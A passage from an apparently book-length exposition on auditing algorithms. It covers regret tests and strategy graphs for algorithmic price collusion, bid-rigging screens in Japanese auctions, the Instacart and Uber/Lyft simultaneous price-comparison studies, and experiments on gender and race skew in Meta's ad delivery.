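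The refinement also reduces the data needed, because the minimum probability in the formula now covers only prices in use. A seller that splits its rounds evenly between two of the ten prices needs about 6 million rounds, or ten weeks at one price a second. The 2025 paper still lists the amount of data required as a limitation and recommends the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

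### Why a weaker standard fails

Many standard learning algorithms guarantee low best-in-hindsight regret, which is easier to achieve than low calibrated regret. Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. A regulator might be tempted to accept low best-in-hindsight regret instead.

Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example of high prices that a test based on best-in-hindsight regret would miss. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The second seller charges 0.66. The first can recognize customers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, well above the competitive level of about 0.50. The first seller earns about 0.178 per customer, and the best single price would have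 earned it about 0.177, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But if it had charged 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 0.191. Calibrated regret includes this forgone profit because it is calculated separately for each price, whereas in best-in-hindsight regret the gain from sorting customers offsets the profit forgone on most of them.

The 2025 paper proves that the problem doesn't depend on such private information. It constructs a market in which a rival can lead a common type of learning algorithm to charge high prices in a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and both have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret. These algorithms favor the price with the best cumulative record. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that they therefore rely on stale data after conditions change. An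 algorithm with low calibrated regret in effect keeps a separate record for each price it uses, so it detects the change sooner.

### What a pass or a fail establishes

One seller passing the audit is weak evidence that the market is competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a market in which one seller uses an algorithm with vanishing calibrated regret and the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution. Prices stay above the competitive level and both sellers benefit. Neither threatens the other, since one never reacts to its rival, and neither could do better by switching algorithms. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the seller with the fixed distribution would fail the audit, which is a good answer if the regulator audits every seller.

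A seller can fail the audit without colluding in the ordinary sense. The audit holds rivals' prices fixed, so it penalizes a seller for anticipating their reactions. In the discussion of pricing speed, the slower of the two retailers with no costs charges $21.43 because it knows that its faster rival will respond. Given the rival's price of $20.36, the slower retailer would have earned about $3.60 more per period by charging $20.09. It therefore has calibrated regret, even though it maximizes its own profit and has no agreement with anyone. A tolerant threshold would let it pass. But the audit in effect requires firms to set prices without regard to their rivals' likely reactions, which Breyer thought a court couldn't order.

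A seller that optimizes badly also fails the test. The simulated Q-learning sellers that got stuck at high prices by mistake would fail, as would those that punished price cuts. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available and a company has no legitimate reason to use one that loses money. That seems defensible as regulation, but a fail shows only that the seller kept forgoing profit, not why.

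The more serious weakness is that the result depends on the seller's cost, which the auditor may not know. In 2025 Hartline and colleagues ran 100 simulations, each a million rounds long, of two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. In most runs the sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The audit estimated the first seller's regret at about 0.012 using its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 using an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor thinks 0.3 is possible. The software used the correct cost, yet it arrived at prices that a competitive seller with higher costs might have charged. Studies of market prices have the same problem distinguishing high costs from collusion.

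Researchers have suggested that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that regulators could require third-party pricing software to log the cost each client enters.

The audit is also limited as evidence of what the software is built to do, because it covers a particular run rather than the algorithm itself. If a seller's program randomly selects whether to collude or compete, and it selects competing, the seller passes, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang say that it should.

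### Asking the software what it would do

Eschenbaum and Meylahn consider a regulator that can take a frozen copy of each firm's pricing policy and check what price it would set in any situation, but can't see the code, the training data or the sales. This resembles forcing a price change and watching the response, except that the regulator can try every possible change without disturbing the market.

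The answers form what they call a strategy graph. Suppose two sellers can each charge a low, middle or high price and remember only the last pair of prices. The auditor draws a dot for each of the nine possible pairs, and an arrow from each dot to the pair that the two policies would choose next. Following the arrows from any dot eventually leads to an attractor, which is a pair, or a repeating cycle of pairs, where prices settle.

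If both sellers always charge the low price, all nine arrows lead directly to "low, low". Now suppose the sellers keep prices high by punishing departures. From almost every other pair, the arrows lead first to "low, low", as punishment, and only then back to "high, high". Three features of the graph reflect the detour:

- Maximum betweenness counts how many dots have a route that passes through the busiest dot outside the attractor. It is 1 in the competitive example and 8 in the collusive one.
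- Attractor in-degree counts how many arrows lead straight into the attractor, counting its own. It falls from 9 to 2.
- Average path length is the mean number of steps to the attractor, which rises because most routes now take two steps.

Eschenbaum and Meylahn derived these measures from the 101 known equilibria of the three-price game. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers with 15 prices each, so each graph had 225 dots. They varied how much the sellers valued the future so that some pairs competed and others did not. For each pair, they compared the graph with the profit gain, which is the share of the possible gain from monopoly that the sellers captured. They also tried another learning algorithm, and a mixed set in which half the pairs combined sellers that had trained with different partners. The table gives the correlations with the profit gain.

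| Feature | Known equilibria | Q-learning | Other algorithm | Including new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.94 | +0.67 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Attractor in-degree | −0.83 | −0.67 | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| Average path length | +0.87 | +0.57 | +0.55 | +0.18 |

A correlation of 0.67 means betweenness accounts for a bit under half of the variation in the profit gain. That is strong for a measure that uses no prices, costs or demand estimates, but much too weak to convict anyone of collusion. The signal is clearest among the most patient sellers, where those with a profit gain above 80% typically had a single dot that lay on the routes from 223 of the 224 others. Among the least patient, hardly any pair sustained high profits, and the auditor could learn nothing from the features.

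The method needs no cost figure, so it avoids the weakness of the regret audit, but it has others. The graph carries no price labels, so it can't show that the attractor is a high price. A bottleneck may come from an operational constraint, or from arbitrary responses in situations that were rare in the software's training. The features also don't separate punishment of price cuts from punishment of price rises, which some Q-learning sellers also practice. Sellers that would respond to one price cut by competing forever escape detection, because the low price dominates their graph. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the method a screen that can direct a regulator's attention, and say that it "is not a finding of collusion".

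It would also be hard to apply outside a simulation. The regulator needs the policies of all the firms and has to verify that they are the ones in use. Real software may keep learning after the snapshot, or respond to data that the regulator doesn't have. The number of situations also grows exponentially with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. Five sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one period produce 759,375 situations, and a memory of two periods produces about 577 billion.

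### What one bidder's record leaves out

The regret audit examines each seller's record separately. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses auctions to prove a general limit on tests of this kind. If two people each toss a coin a thousand times, either list of results can look perfectly random even if the two lists are identical, and only someone who has both can notice. Likewise, if each bidder's history looks the same whether or not its bids depend on another bidder's, a test that reads one history and has a 5% false alarm rate will also flag dependent bidders 5% of the time, however long the history is. Xu and colleagues argue more tentatively that regret audits can miss such dependence too, if ordinary competitive bidding is noisy enough.

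Bids can be correlated even when no one has arranged it. Researchers deployed 20 language models from 19 developers with three different prompts each, and had the resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions. They then removed the part of each bid that visible features of the auction could explain. The remaining parts had a correlation of 0.053 between agents built on the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) and 0.0001 between agents built on different models. The same-model effect is real on average but small, and for some developers' models it was absent or slightly negative. The agents had no agreement, so the correlation doesn't suggest one, but it does suggest that a regulator should ask which model each firm uses.

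A regulator who has every bidder's bids can do considerably more. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) studied Japanese auctions for public works, where firms submit sealed bids and the lowest wins. They found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid. In a 2021 version of the paper, they report this gap in about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones.

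The gap is suspicious because winners could have asked for more. If a firm regularly wins at 90 when the next bid is 95, it could have bid 93 and still won. This is forgone profit again, but the firm doesn't have to experiment with its bids for the auditor to detect it, because the auditor can work out from the auction's rules and the rivals' bids which other bids would have won. The auditor also doesn't need to know the firm's cost, since winning just as often at a higher price is more profitable at any cost. Cost does matter when judging whether the firm should have bid lower. In the city auctions, a bid 2% lower would have won about four and a half times as often, which would have been more profitable unless the firm's costs exceeded roughly 97% of its bid.

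Investigations by Japan's competition authority provide a check. The authority accused four groups of firms in the national data of rigging bids. In three, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. It persisted in the fourth, a group of prestressed concrete makers that at first denied the charges and appears to have gone on colluding for some time.

These data are unusually good, because in Japan all the bids become public after the auction. For kettles, an outsider can often collect every competing shop's prices but not what each shop sold, so they can't repeat the calculation. Even for the auctions, Chassang and his co-authors don't treat a failed test as proof of collusion. Their model assumes that winning one contract doesn't affect a firm's costs on the next, so a builder with a nearly full order book might fail the test without colluding.

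## What do same-time price comparisons between shoppers establish?

An online shop can show two customers different prices for the same item at the same moment without either noticing, although studies of market prices usually treat a seller as having one price at a time. Outsiders can detect these differences by asking many people to look up the item at once and comparing the prices they see. They don't need to know the shop's costs or estimate demand.

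Two shoppers' screens can show different prices for several reasons. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, distinguish pricing based on information about the customer from dynamic pricing, which follows supply and demand, as when an airline raises fares because a flight is almost full. A company may also run an experiment, showing different prices to random groups of customers to learn how each group responds. Comparing prices at the same time largely rules out dynamic pricing for goods like crackers, whose supply hardly changes from one minute to the next.

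### The Instacart study

Instacart is an American platform that sells groceries from local stores. In September 2025, the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports and the journalism organization More Perfect Union jointly tested its prices. Volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and filled their baskets with the same 18 to 20 items. They took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything.

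The researchers ran five tests, at three Safeway and two Target stores. 437 people reported prices, but many had missed an item, picked the wrong size or chosen the wrong store, so the analysis used 193 submissions. Of the items tested, 74% had more than one price. On those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. A dozen eggs at a Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

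Public debate about these results conflated four claims: that prices differ, that chance decides who sees which price, that personal data play a part, and that the system optimizes for a particular goal. The screenshots establish that prices differ. The volunteers were not representative of Instacart's customers, and the researchers discarded more than half of the submissions, but neither fact could create a price difference between two accurate screenshots. Instacart does not dispute the differences.

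Fourteen of the usable submissions came from people sitting together in a conference room about a mile from the store. Their results looked the same as those from the video calls, so differences in the shoppers' locations can't explain the pattern. A smaller check in November, with 88 volunteers and two products at 15 retailers, found similar variation at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. Instacart said ten retailers were testing prices on its platform.

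### Did chance sort the shoppers?

Shoppers fell into groups whose members saw the same price for every item. At a Target in Saint Paul, seven groups covered nearly everyone. The software evidently assigned each shopper a whole set of prices, since this pattern would be very unlikely if it had drawn each price separately for each shopper. With two possible prices on each of 15 items, there would be 32,768 possible price combinations, and even one matching pair among 45 shoppers would be unlikely.

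Instacart says that it assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store location, and that some saw prices slightly above the earlier price and others slightly below it. The bundles are consistent with this account, but equally consistent with the company having sorted people by shopping history. The groups differed in size. About a quarter of the Saint Paul shoppers saw the lowest total, and 5% saw the highest. This isn't evidence against random assignment, because an experimenter may choose to show an unusual price to only a few people.

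Outsiders can check one consequence of random assignment, which is that the groups should differ in their traits only by chance. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and frequency of Instacart use, first one trait at a time and then together in regressions. The differences were small and not statistically significant. A crude rule, such as adding 10% for high earners, would probably have shown up.

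A subtler rule might not have. The four online tests produced 179 usable submissions, or about 45 per store, so splitting one store's shoppers into two equal groups leaves a little over 20 in each. Suppose that basket totals have a standard deviation of $3, a plausible figure for the Seattle Safeway, and that each group has 20 people. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

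$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{20}+\frac{3^2}{20}} \approx 0.95.$$

A true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly $2.70, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The test would miss a true difference of $1.90 about half the time, and one of $1 about five times in six. Pooling all 193 shoppers lowers the detectable difference to about $1.20 if a trait divides them in half, which is still more than 1% of a basket. The detectable difference would be larger for traits that only a few volunteers shared.

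The result on shopping history comes only from the two Target stores, because the researchers did not collect histories in the Safeway tests. Target says it has no business relationship with Instacart, which copied Target's public prices and was testing how much to add for its own costs. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether history mattered in a test that a grocery chain ran for itself.

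Volunteers could not report everything that a company might know about them. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two members of the investigating organizations, compares Instacart's account with its patents, which mention purchase history, income and household size. Instacart replied that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". This is reasonable, because a patent describes what a company could build, not what it runs. But Instacart also told the researchers that consumer brands advertising on its platform may use behavioral data to decide on discounts. Personal data could therefore affect what a customer pays even if the price tests ignored that data.

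### Changing one thing about the shopper

Earlier investigators learned more about how personal data affected prices by changing the data. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount that Amazon customers once deleted their browser cookies and saw DVD prices fall. Amazon said it had tested different prices but had not based them on demographics, and it refunded the customers affected. In 2012 researchers found that the office supply chain Staples charged less online if the visitor appeared to be within 20 miles of a competing store. Lower-income customers paid more on average because fewer of them lived near a competitor. An auditor who had compared prices only with incomes might have concluded that Staples priced by income, when its rule used location.

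Hannak and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, combined both approaches. They had 300 people search 16 shopping and travel sites, and repeated every search at the same moment from two identical automated browsers to measure noise. They found differences beyond this noise on nine sites. They then used test accounts to trace some of these differences to a single feature, such as being logged in or using a phone. On two travel sites, they found shoppers split into random groups much like those Instacart describes.

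The same design would have tested Instacart's claim more directly. If twenty new accounts with identical details are assigned to different price groups, chance or something equivalent to it must determine the assignment. If changing the income or history attached to an account then moves it between groups more often than chance would, personal data also affect the assignment.

### What the experiment was for

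The strongest evidence of purpose is an email exchange between Costco and Instacart, which Costco accidentally sent to Consumer Reports when asked for comment. KSL's *Instacart's AI technology is hiking prices as much as 20%* quotes the investigators as saying the exchange confirmed that the motive was to measure how sensitive customers are to price. The term used in the emails was "smart rounding", according to *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025).

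Instacart says publicly that its tests measure how shoppers as a whole respond to an item's price, so that retailers know where lower prices would do the most good. In RetailWire's *Are Instacart's Pricing Experiments Unethical?* (2025), the Consumer Reports journalist Derek Kravitz says the aim is to find out how far a retailer can raise a price before customers stop buying. Both uses need the same data. Instacart's marketing tells retailers that the software can raise sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%, which is closer to Kravitz's description.

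The prices alone could not have settled this, because a price experiment is run to collect information and need not maximize profit on the sales an outsider observes. The kettle shop would earn $400 a week at $10, $420 at $12 and $360 at $14. Suppose its software underestimates sales at $12 and so charges $10. For one week, the shop shows each price to a third of its customers. It earns about $393, slightly less than usual, but learns that $12 would bring in $420. It can then switch to $12 and earn $20 more a week than it did at $10.

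An outsider who saw only the $14 price that week and assumed the shop was maximizing profit would infer that a kettle costs the shop at least $8.40. An outsider who saw all three prices could guess that the shop was experimenting, but not how it would use the results, because a shop maximizing only revenue could run the same experiment and then go back to $10.

The Instacart volunteers also found prices that are hard to explain as a simple test of demand. Everyone at the Seattle Safeway could buy a box of Premium saltines for $3.99, but different shoppers saw a crossed-out "original" price of $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69. The different original prices may have been a test of whether a larger apparent discount sells more crackers. Or a test of the regular price may have kept running while a promotion overrode it, in which case nobody intended the different discounts.

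### The $1,200 estimate

The study's most widely repeated figure is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. The researchers multiplied the 7% variation in basket totals by $17,424, Instacart's own estimate of such a household's yearly grocery spending, to get about $1,220.

The 7% is a gap between baskets. At each of the five stores, the highest total listed in the study was between 4.5% and 8.4% above the lowest. A household would pay $1,200 more than another only if it was always in an expensive group and the other was always in a cheap one. Consumer Reports (2025) included this condition in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writing that some households would pay that much more if Instacart applied the pricing "consistently from consumer to consumer". In the study's looser conclusion, Instacart's tactics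 alone could cost a household this amount.

Nobody measured whether shoppers stay in the same group. If Instacart instead reassigned every household at random each week, weeks with higher and lower prices would largely cancel out. A household that spends $17,424 a year spends about $335 a week. If weekly totals had a standard deviation of 2.5%, or about $8, the standard deviation over a year would be about $60, and only about one household in 40 would pay more than $120 above the average.

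The average price may not have risen. The researchers did not know what each item had cost before the tests, so they could not calculate an overcharge. For a box of Wheat Thins at the Seattle Safeway, the study reports the share of shoppers who saw each price. The average was $4.73, and the last column below shows how far that was from each possible starting price.

| Price | Share of shoppers | Average change if this was the earlier price |
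|---|---|---|
| $3.99 | 8% | +$0.74 |
| $4.31 | 8% | +$0.42 |
| $4.69 | 22% | +$0.04 |
| $4.89 | 62% | −$0.16 |

If the crackers used to cost $4.89, the experiment saved shoppers money on average. Gardner and Gedye contrast Instacart's claim that most customers see the standard price with their finding that 92% of shoppers would have paid more than the lowest price, but both can be true because the standard price need not be the lowest. The 92% figure comes from the Seattle store alone. At a Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

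Instacart calls the yearly projection of $1,200 "completely wrong" and says that the basket was atypical and the tests were short. Its objection to the projection is sound, but any household that did stay in an expensive group would have had no way of knowing it was in one.

### Two riders, one route

Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* applied the method to Uber and Lyft in March and April 2026. The tests involved 174 volunteers and included checking fares on 30 routes without booking. Most volunteers looked within six minutes of one another, and many within the same minute. The median gap between the lowest and highest groups of prices was 42.4%. On one Kansas City route, 55 people saw 29 different prices.

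Same-time comparisons rule out fewer explanations for differences in ride prices than in grocery prices. A box of crackers is the same product for every shopper, but a ride depends on which driver is nearby, how long the pickup will take and exactly where the phone appears to be. Consumer Reports acknowledges that it couldn't control for these factors. Uber argues that two requests made at different moments are not for the same trip. Lyft suggests that dozens of volunteers checking one route may have made demand for that route appear higher.

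Lyft's explanation looks weak for most routes. Christo Wilson, who worked on the earlier study of Amazon sellers and has audited ride-hailing prices, doubted that a few dozen people could have such an effect outside a very busy area. Many volunteers also saw almost identical fares. On a New York route, 17 of 29 riders saw a price between $47.94 and $47.96, which suggests a common base fare from which some prices departed.

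Fares from one Lyft route in Atlanta help separate some of the causes of price differences. On that route, 37 volunteers all captured their fares at 8:26 one evening. Most saw a starting fare of about $12.93 or $14.99, a gap of 16%. After discounts, the prices ran from $2.28 to $14.99. Both companies say that they use personal data to offer discounts but not to set base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this. Most of the spread therefore came from discounts, which the companies admit to personalizing. The 16% gap in starting fares is unexplained, but it might reflect a random test like Instacart's or different estimates of the pickup.

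A price difference between shoppers might even be a fault. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), Chen, Mislove and Wilson ran 43 simulated copies of the Uber app across parts of Manhattan and San Francisco for four weeks. Because they controlled each copy's location, they could compare what neighboring customers would see. Some copies briefly received out-of-date surge prices, the higher fares Uber charges when demand is strong. Uber confirmed that a bug was the cause, so the difference was unintended.

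Same-time comparisons work better for checking discounts, because other riders' fares show the going price. One volunteer's app showed a fare cut from $82.08 to $65.95, while 40 others on the route saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. Consumer Reports counted 12.4% of the advertised discounts as being of this kind. Uber says that a crossed-out price next to a message such as "Fares lower than usual" compares the fare with past ones. Even if that is true here, the volunteer's fare was about the same as the other riders' fares.

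### Following the fare to the driver

Comparing passengers' prices does not show how the company divides the fare. Uber in the UK used to take a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. At 25%, a £20 fare gave the driver £15 and Uber £5, and any change that raised total fares raised the income of both. Since early 2023, when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London, the passenger's price and the driver's pay have varied independently. The driver might now get £15 or £11 from the same £20 fare, and an audit of passengers' screens would show no difference.

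Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, obtained data on both passenger fares and driver pay by working with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps drivers use their legal right to a copy of their data. The study covers 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers between 2016 and 2024. In the year after the change, Uber's median share of fares rose, and its share of some trips was as much as 50%. Passengers paid more, most drivers earned less per hour, and drivers spent more time waiting for work. Pay for past trips also became a poor guide to pay for similar ones.

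These records come from Uber's own systems, so the researchers did not have to estimate the split from screenshots. The comparison over time is weaker, because the drivers volunteered and other conditions may have changed in 2023 along with the pricing. Uber certainly stopped using a fixed share, but it is less certain how much of the fall in hourly pay this caused.

The share of fares that Uber keeps has also risen in the United States, from 32% in 2022 to 42% by the end of 2024, according to Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, whose work Consumer Reports cites. Consumer Reports also matched volunteer riders with drivers in Portland, Oregon, and compared their receipts. Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of the fares, though the test was small and Portland has its own fees and minimum pay.

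One would expect a rising share if the software maximized Uber's margin on each trip, but also if managers set a higher target for the company's share and the software maximized completed trips subject to that target. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to see how the split changes when a driver or passenger becomes more likely to refuse, but the records of completed trips omit many refusals.

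### From screenshots to company records

Instacart ended the tests less than two weeks after the study appeared. Fortune (2025) quotes its promise that "from now on, Instacart will not support any item price testing services". It still lets retailers and brands test promotions, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Brands may still use behavioral data through those promotions. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its algorithmic pricing and its agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

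The House Oversight Committee (2026) opened an inquiry in March with letters to Instacart, Uber, Lyft and two travel companies. Its chairman wrote in September that consumers often can't tell whether a price reflects supply and demand or an estimate of the most they would pay. By then the FTC had proposed a policy under which a company may be violating the law if it uses personal data to set prices without clearly disclosing this, and customers reasonably expect prices not to depend on such data. Connecticut and Maryland banned some forms of personalized pricing the same year.

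On October 28 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Lyft, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that the orders cover the inputs, tools and procedures behind consumer prices and workers' pay, and that each company has 45 days to respond. The FTC does not accuse anyone of breaking the law in these orders, and it has announced no date for publishing what it learns.

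## What do ad-delivery experiments reveal about the platform's part in who sees an ad?

Delivery skew is a demographic difference in who sees an ad that the advertiser's own targeting does not explain. Auditors can measure it with the tools that any advertiser gets. On Facebook and Instagram they also know the outline of the auction rule that decides who sees an ad, because the owner of both, Meta, has made it public. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give it as

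$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}.$$

The ad with the highest total value wins. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the ad's content, including its text and image. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each person, so Meta's models determine the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality score, and the advertiser sees none of them.

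### One delivery pattern, two causes

Suppose an ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 when the viewer is a man and 0.15 when the viewer is a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 0.20, the ad wins only among men.

Now suppose Meta predicts 2% for everyone, so the ad is always worth 0.25, but shops compete harder for women. The best rival ad is worth 0.20 for men and 0.30 for women. Again, only men see the ad. The advertiser gets the same report whether Meta's predictions or other advertisers caused the skew.

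Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, argue that competition among advertisers explains a skew in who saw an ad on Facebook. They ran an ad reading "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries, open to all adults. Over 20% more men than women saw it. They found no sign that women were less available on the platform, and the gap was unrelated to women's education, employment or general inequality in each country. In separate data, women were on average more expensive to reach than men, especially at the ages where the ad's gap was widest. Women who clicked on an online retailer's ads were more likely than men to buy something, which may explain the higher price. Men also received more impressions than women when Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar campaigns on three other platforms.

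Price may have affected who saw the ad even though clicks from men and women cost nearly the same on average. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click cost about 12 cents for either sex, and only a tiny fraction of a cent more for women. The advertiser paid only for the auctions it won, and its maximum bid started at 20 cents a click and rose in just 29 countries. Women who would have cost more than the maximum never saw the ad, so the average leaves out their prices.

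Lambrecht and Tucker also point out that women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, which seems to rule out that Meta had learned women weren't interested. The Technology Policy Institute's *Algorithms overview presentation Fall 2017* (2017) shows that among people aged 25 to 34, men received about 663,000 impressions and clicked on 0.13% of them, while women received about 496,000 and clicked on 0.15%.

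This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it covers only the women to whom Facebook chose to show the ad. If Facebook's model underestimated women's interest in science careers, it would have picked the few women with the strongest signs of interest, and they might well have clicked more often than the men. The click rates are evidence against women being less interested than men, but they can't show what Facebook predicted.

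If the competition explanation is right, the coded objective did not involve gender. Lambrecht and Tucker think a regulator who read the code would probably have found an algorithm that minimized advertisers' costs, and could not have predicted the skew without knowing what other advertisers were paying.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested the effect of competition by running the same ad to the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. At the lowest budgets, more than 55% of the people who saw the ad were men, and at the highest, fewer than 45% were. Because only the budget changed, this is good evidence that low-budget campaigns lose the auctions to show ads to women.

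### Two ads, one audience

To test whether Facebook's own assessment of an ad also affects who sees it, Ali and colleagues ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Facebook should consider the same people for both ads, so both compete against the same other ads.

In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of men and women are online. The best rival ad is worth 0.20 for every man and for half the women, and 0.30 for the other half. An ad worth 0.25 for everyone reaches all the men and half the women, so its audience is 67% men. A second ad with the same value gets the same split, so both audiences are heavily skewed but don't differ from each other. If Meta instead predicts that 3% of women will click on the second ad, that ad is worth 0.35 for women and reaches all of them, and its audience is 50% men. The 17-point gap between the two ads comes from how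 Meta valued them. Auditors therefore compare the ads with each other rather than with an even split.

Competition from other advertisers can still affect the gap between paired ads. If Meta predicted a 3% click rate for the second ad among both men and women, that ad would also win every auction, and the gap would again be 17 points. A more appealing ad can outbid rivals for expensive viewers, much as an ad with a bigger budget can. A small gap might therefore arise even if Meta's predictions for each ad were the same for both sexes. The budget test suggests how large this effect could be: a fiftyfold increase in budget moved the share of men by a little over ten points.

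Ali and colleagues found far larger gaps. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. The researchers then removed the ads' parts and put them back one by one. With only a link and a blank image, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics ad's was 40%. Adding a headline or text made little difference, but adding the picture restored nearly all of the skew.

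The skew was there from the start of each run, so it did not arise from Facebook sending the ads to everyone at first and then following the clicks. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women seeing the ads reversed within an hour, although click rates had not changed significantly.

In the most direct test, Ali and colleagues took five images likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98% transparent, so that each looked like a white square on the screen but the file still held the image data. When they aimed the ads at all American adults on Facebook, the invisible "male" images reached audiences of about 60% men, and the invisible "female" images reached audiences of about 45% men. The visible versions reached similar audiences. Viewers could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see,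 so Facebook's software must have classified the images and steered the ads accordingly.

The researchers also advertised 11 kinds of job, with five pictures for each. Lumber ads reached an audience that was over 90% men and over 70% white, while janitor ads reached one that was over 65% women and over 75% Black. Among housing ads, the audience was an estimated 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses for sale. These results are specific to the ads tested, and other employers' lumber ads may reach a more or less skewed audience.

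Facebook reports the gender and region of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers used region to infer race. From North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, they built and uploaded a list that contained only white voters from some regions and only Black voters from others. They repeated the test with the regions swapped for the housing ads but not for the job ads, so a regional preference in the job ad results could be mistaken for a racial one.

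### Controlling for qualifications

A platform could defend some of these results. A nursing ad might reach mostly women only because few people are qualified to be nurses and most of them are women. US law lets employers prefer candidates with genuine occupational qualifications.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with this by advertising the same kind of job at two employers with different gender mixes. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The jobs have similar requirements, so anyone qualified for one is about as qualified for the other. The researchers also paired software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweler. They avoided gendered text and images, and targeted each pair of ads at three audiences on both Facebook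 and LinkedIn.

On Facebook, all nine tests found a significant skew that matched the gender differences in the existing workforce. Women made up a larger share of the audience for the Instacart ad than for the Domino's ad, and the Netflix and jeweler ads also skewed toward women compared with the ads they were paired with. This consistency makes it hard to attribute the skew to one ad being stronger overall.

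Eight of the nine LinkedIn tests found no significant skew, and the other found a barely significant one in the unexpected direction. These results are limited evidence of neutrality. LinkedIn doesn't report gender, so the researchers inferred it from counties, and LinkedIn hides counties where two or fewer people saw an ad. In the runs with published counts, the hidden counties accounted for 31% to 44% of impressions. In one of these runs, women made up 49% of the audience whose gender could be inferred for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. With samples of that size, a skew must be at least about nine percentage points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

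Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, applied the same idea to race. In the United States, 25% of students at for-profit colleges are Black, compared with 14% at public ones. The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with public ones that were also fairly easy to get into and offered online degrees:

| For-profit college | Black students | Public college | Black students |
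|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | 79% | Colorado State | 7% |
| American InterContinental | 29% | Fort Hays State | 2% |
| Monroe | 42% | Arizona State | 7% |

The ads used the same headline except for the college's name, and showed a picture of the campus or a logo but no faces. Each pair ran on two audiences, with the regions swapped between them. In all six tests the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users, and in five the difference was significant. The exception was one of the two tests of the middle pair, whose student bodies differ least.

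The researchers then used typical ads from the colleges' own campaigns, which tended to show Black students for the for-profit colleges and white students for the public ones. The skew grew for every pair of colleges. In one comparison of Strayer and Colorado State, it rose from 7 percentage points to 11. The advertiser's choice of picture and the platform's response to it both contributed to the larger skew, and a college that wanted a balanced audience could have removed only the part caused by its choice of picture.

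The researchers also tested ads for three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's ad was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the public college advertised alongside it. The difference was significant for two of the three universities.

The control is looser here than in the jobs study. Colleges with similar entry standards may still be more familiar to some groups than to others, and some people may have relatives who studied there. Imana and colleagues could only reduce this problem, by choosing non-elite colleges and advertising to people in another state.

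### Which part of the rule produced the skew?

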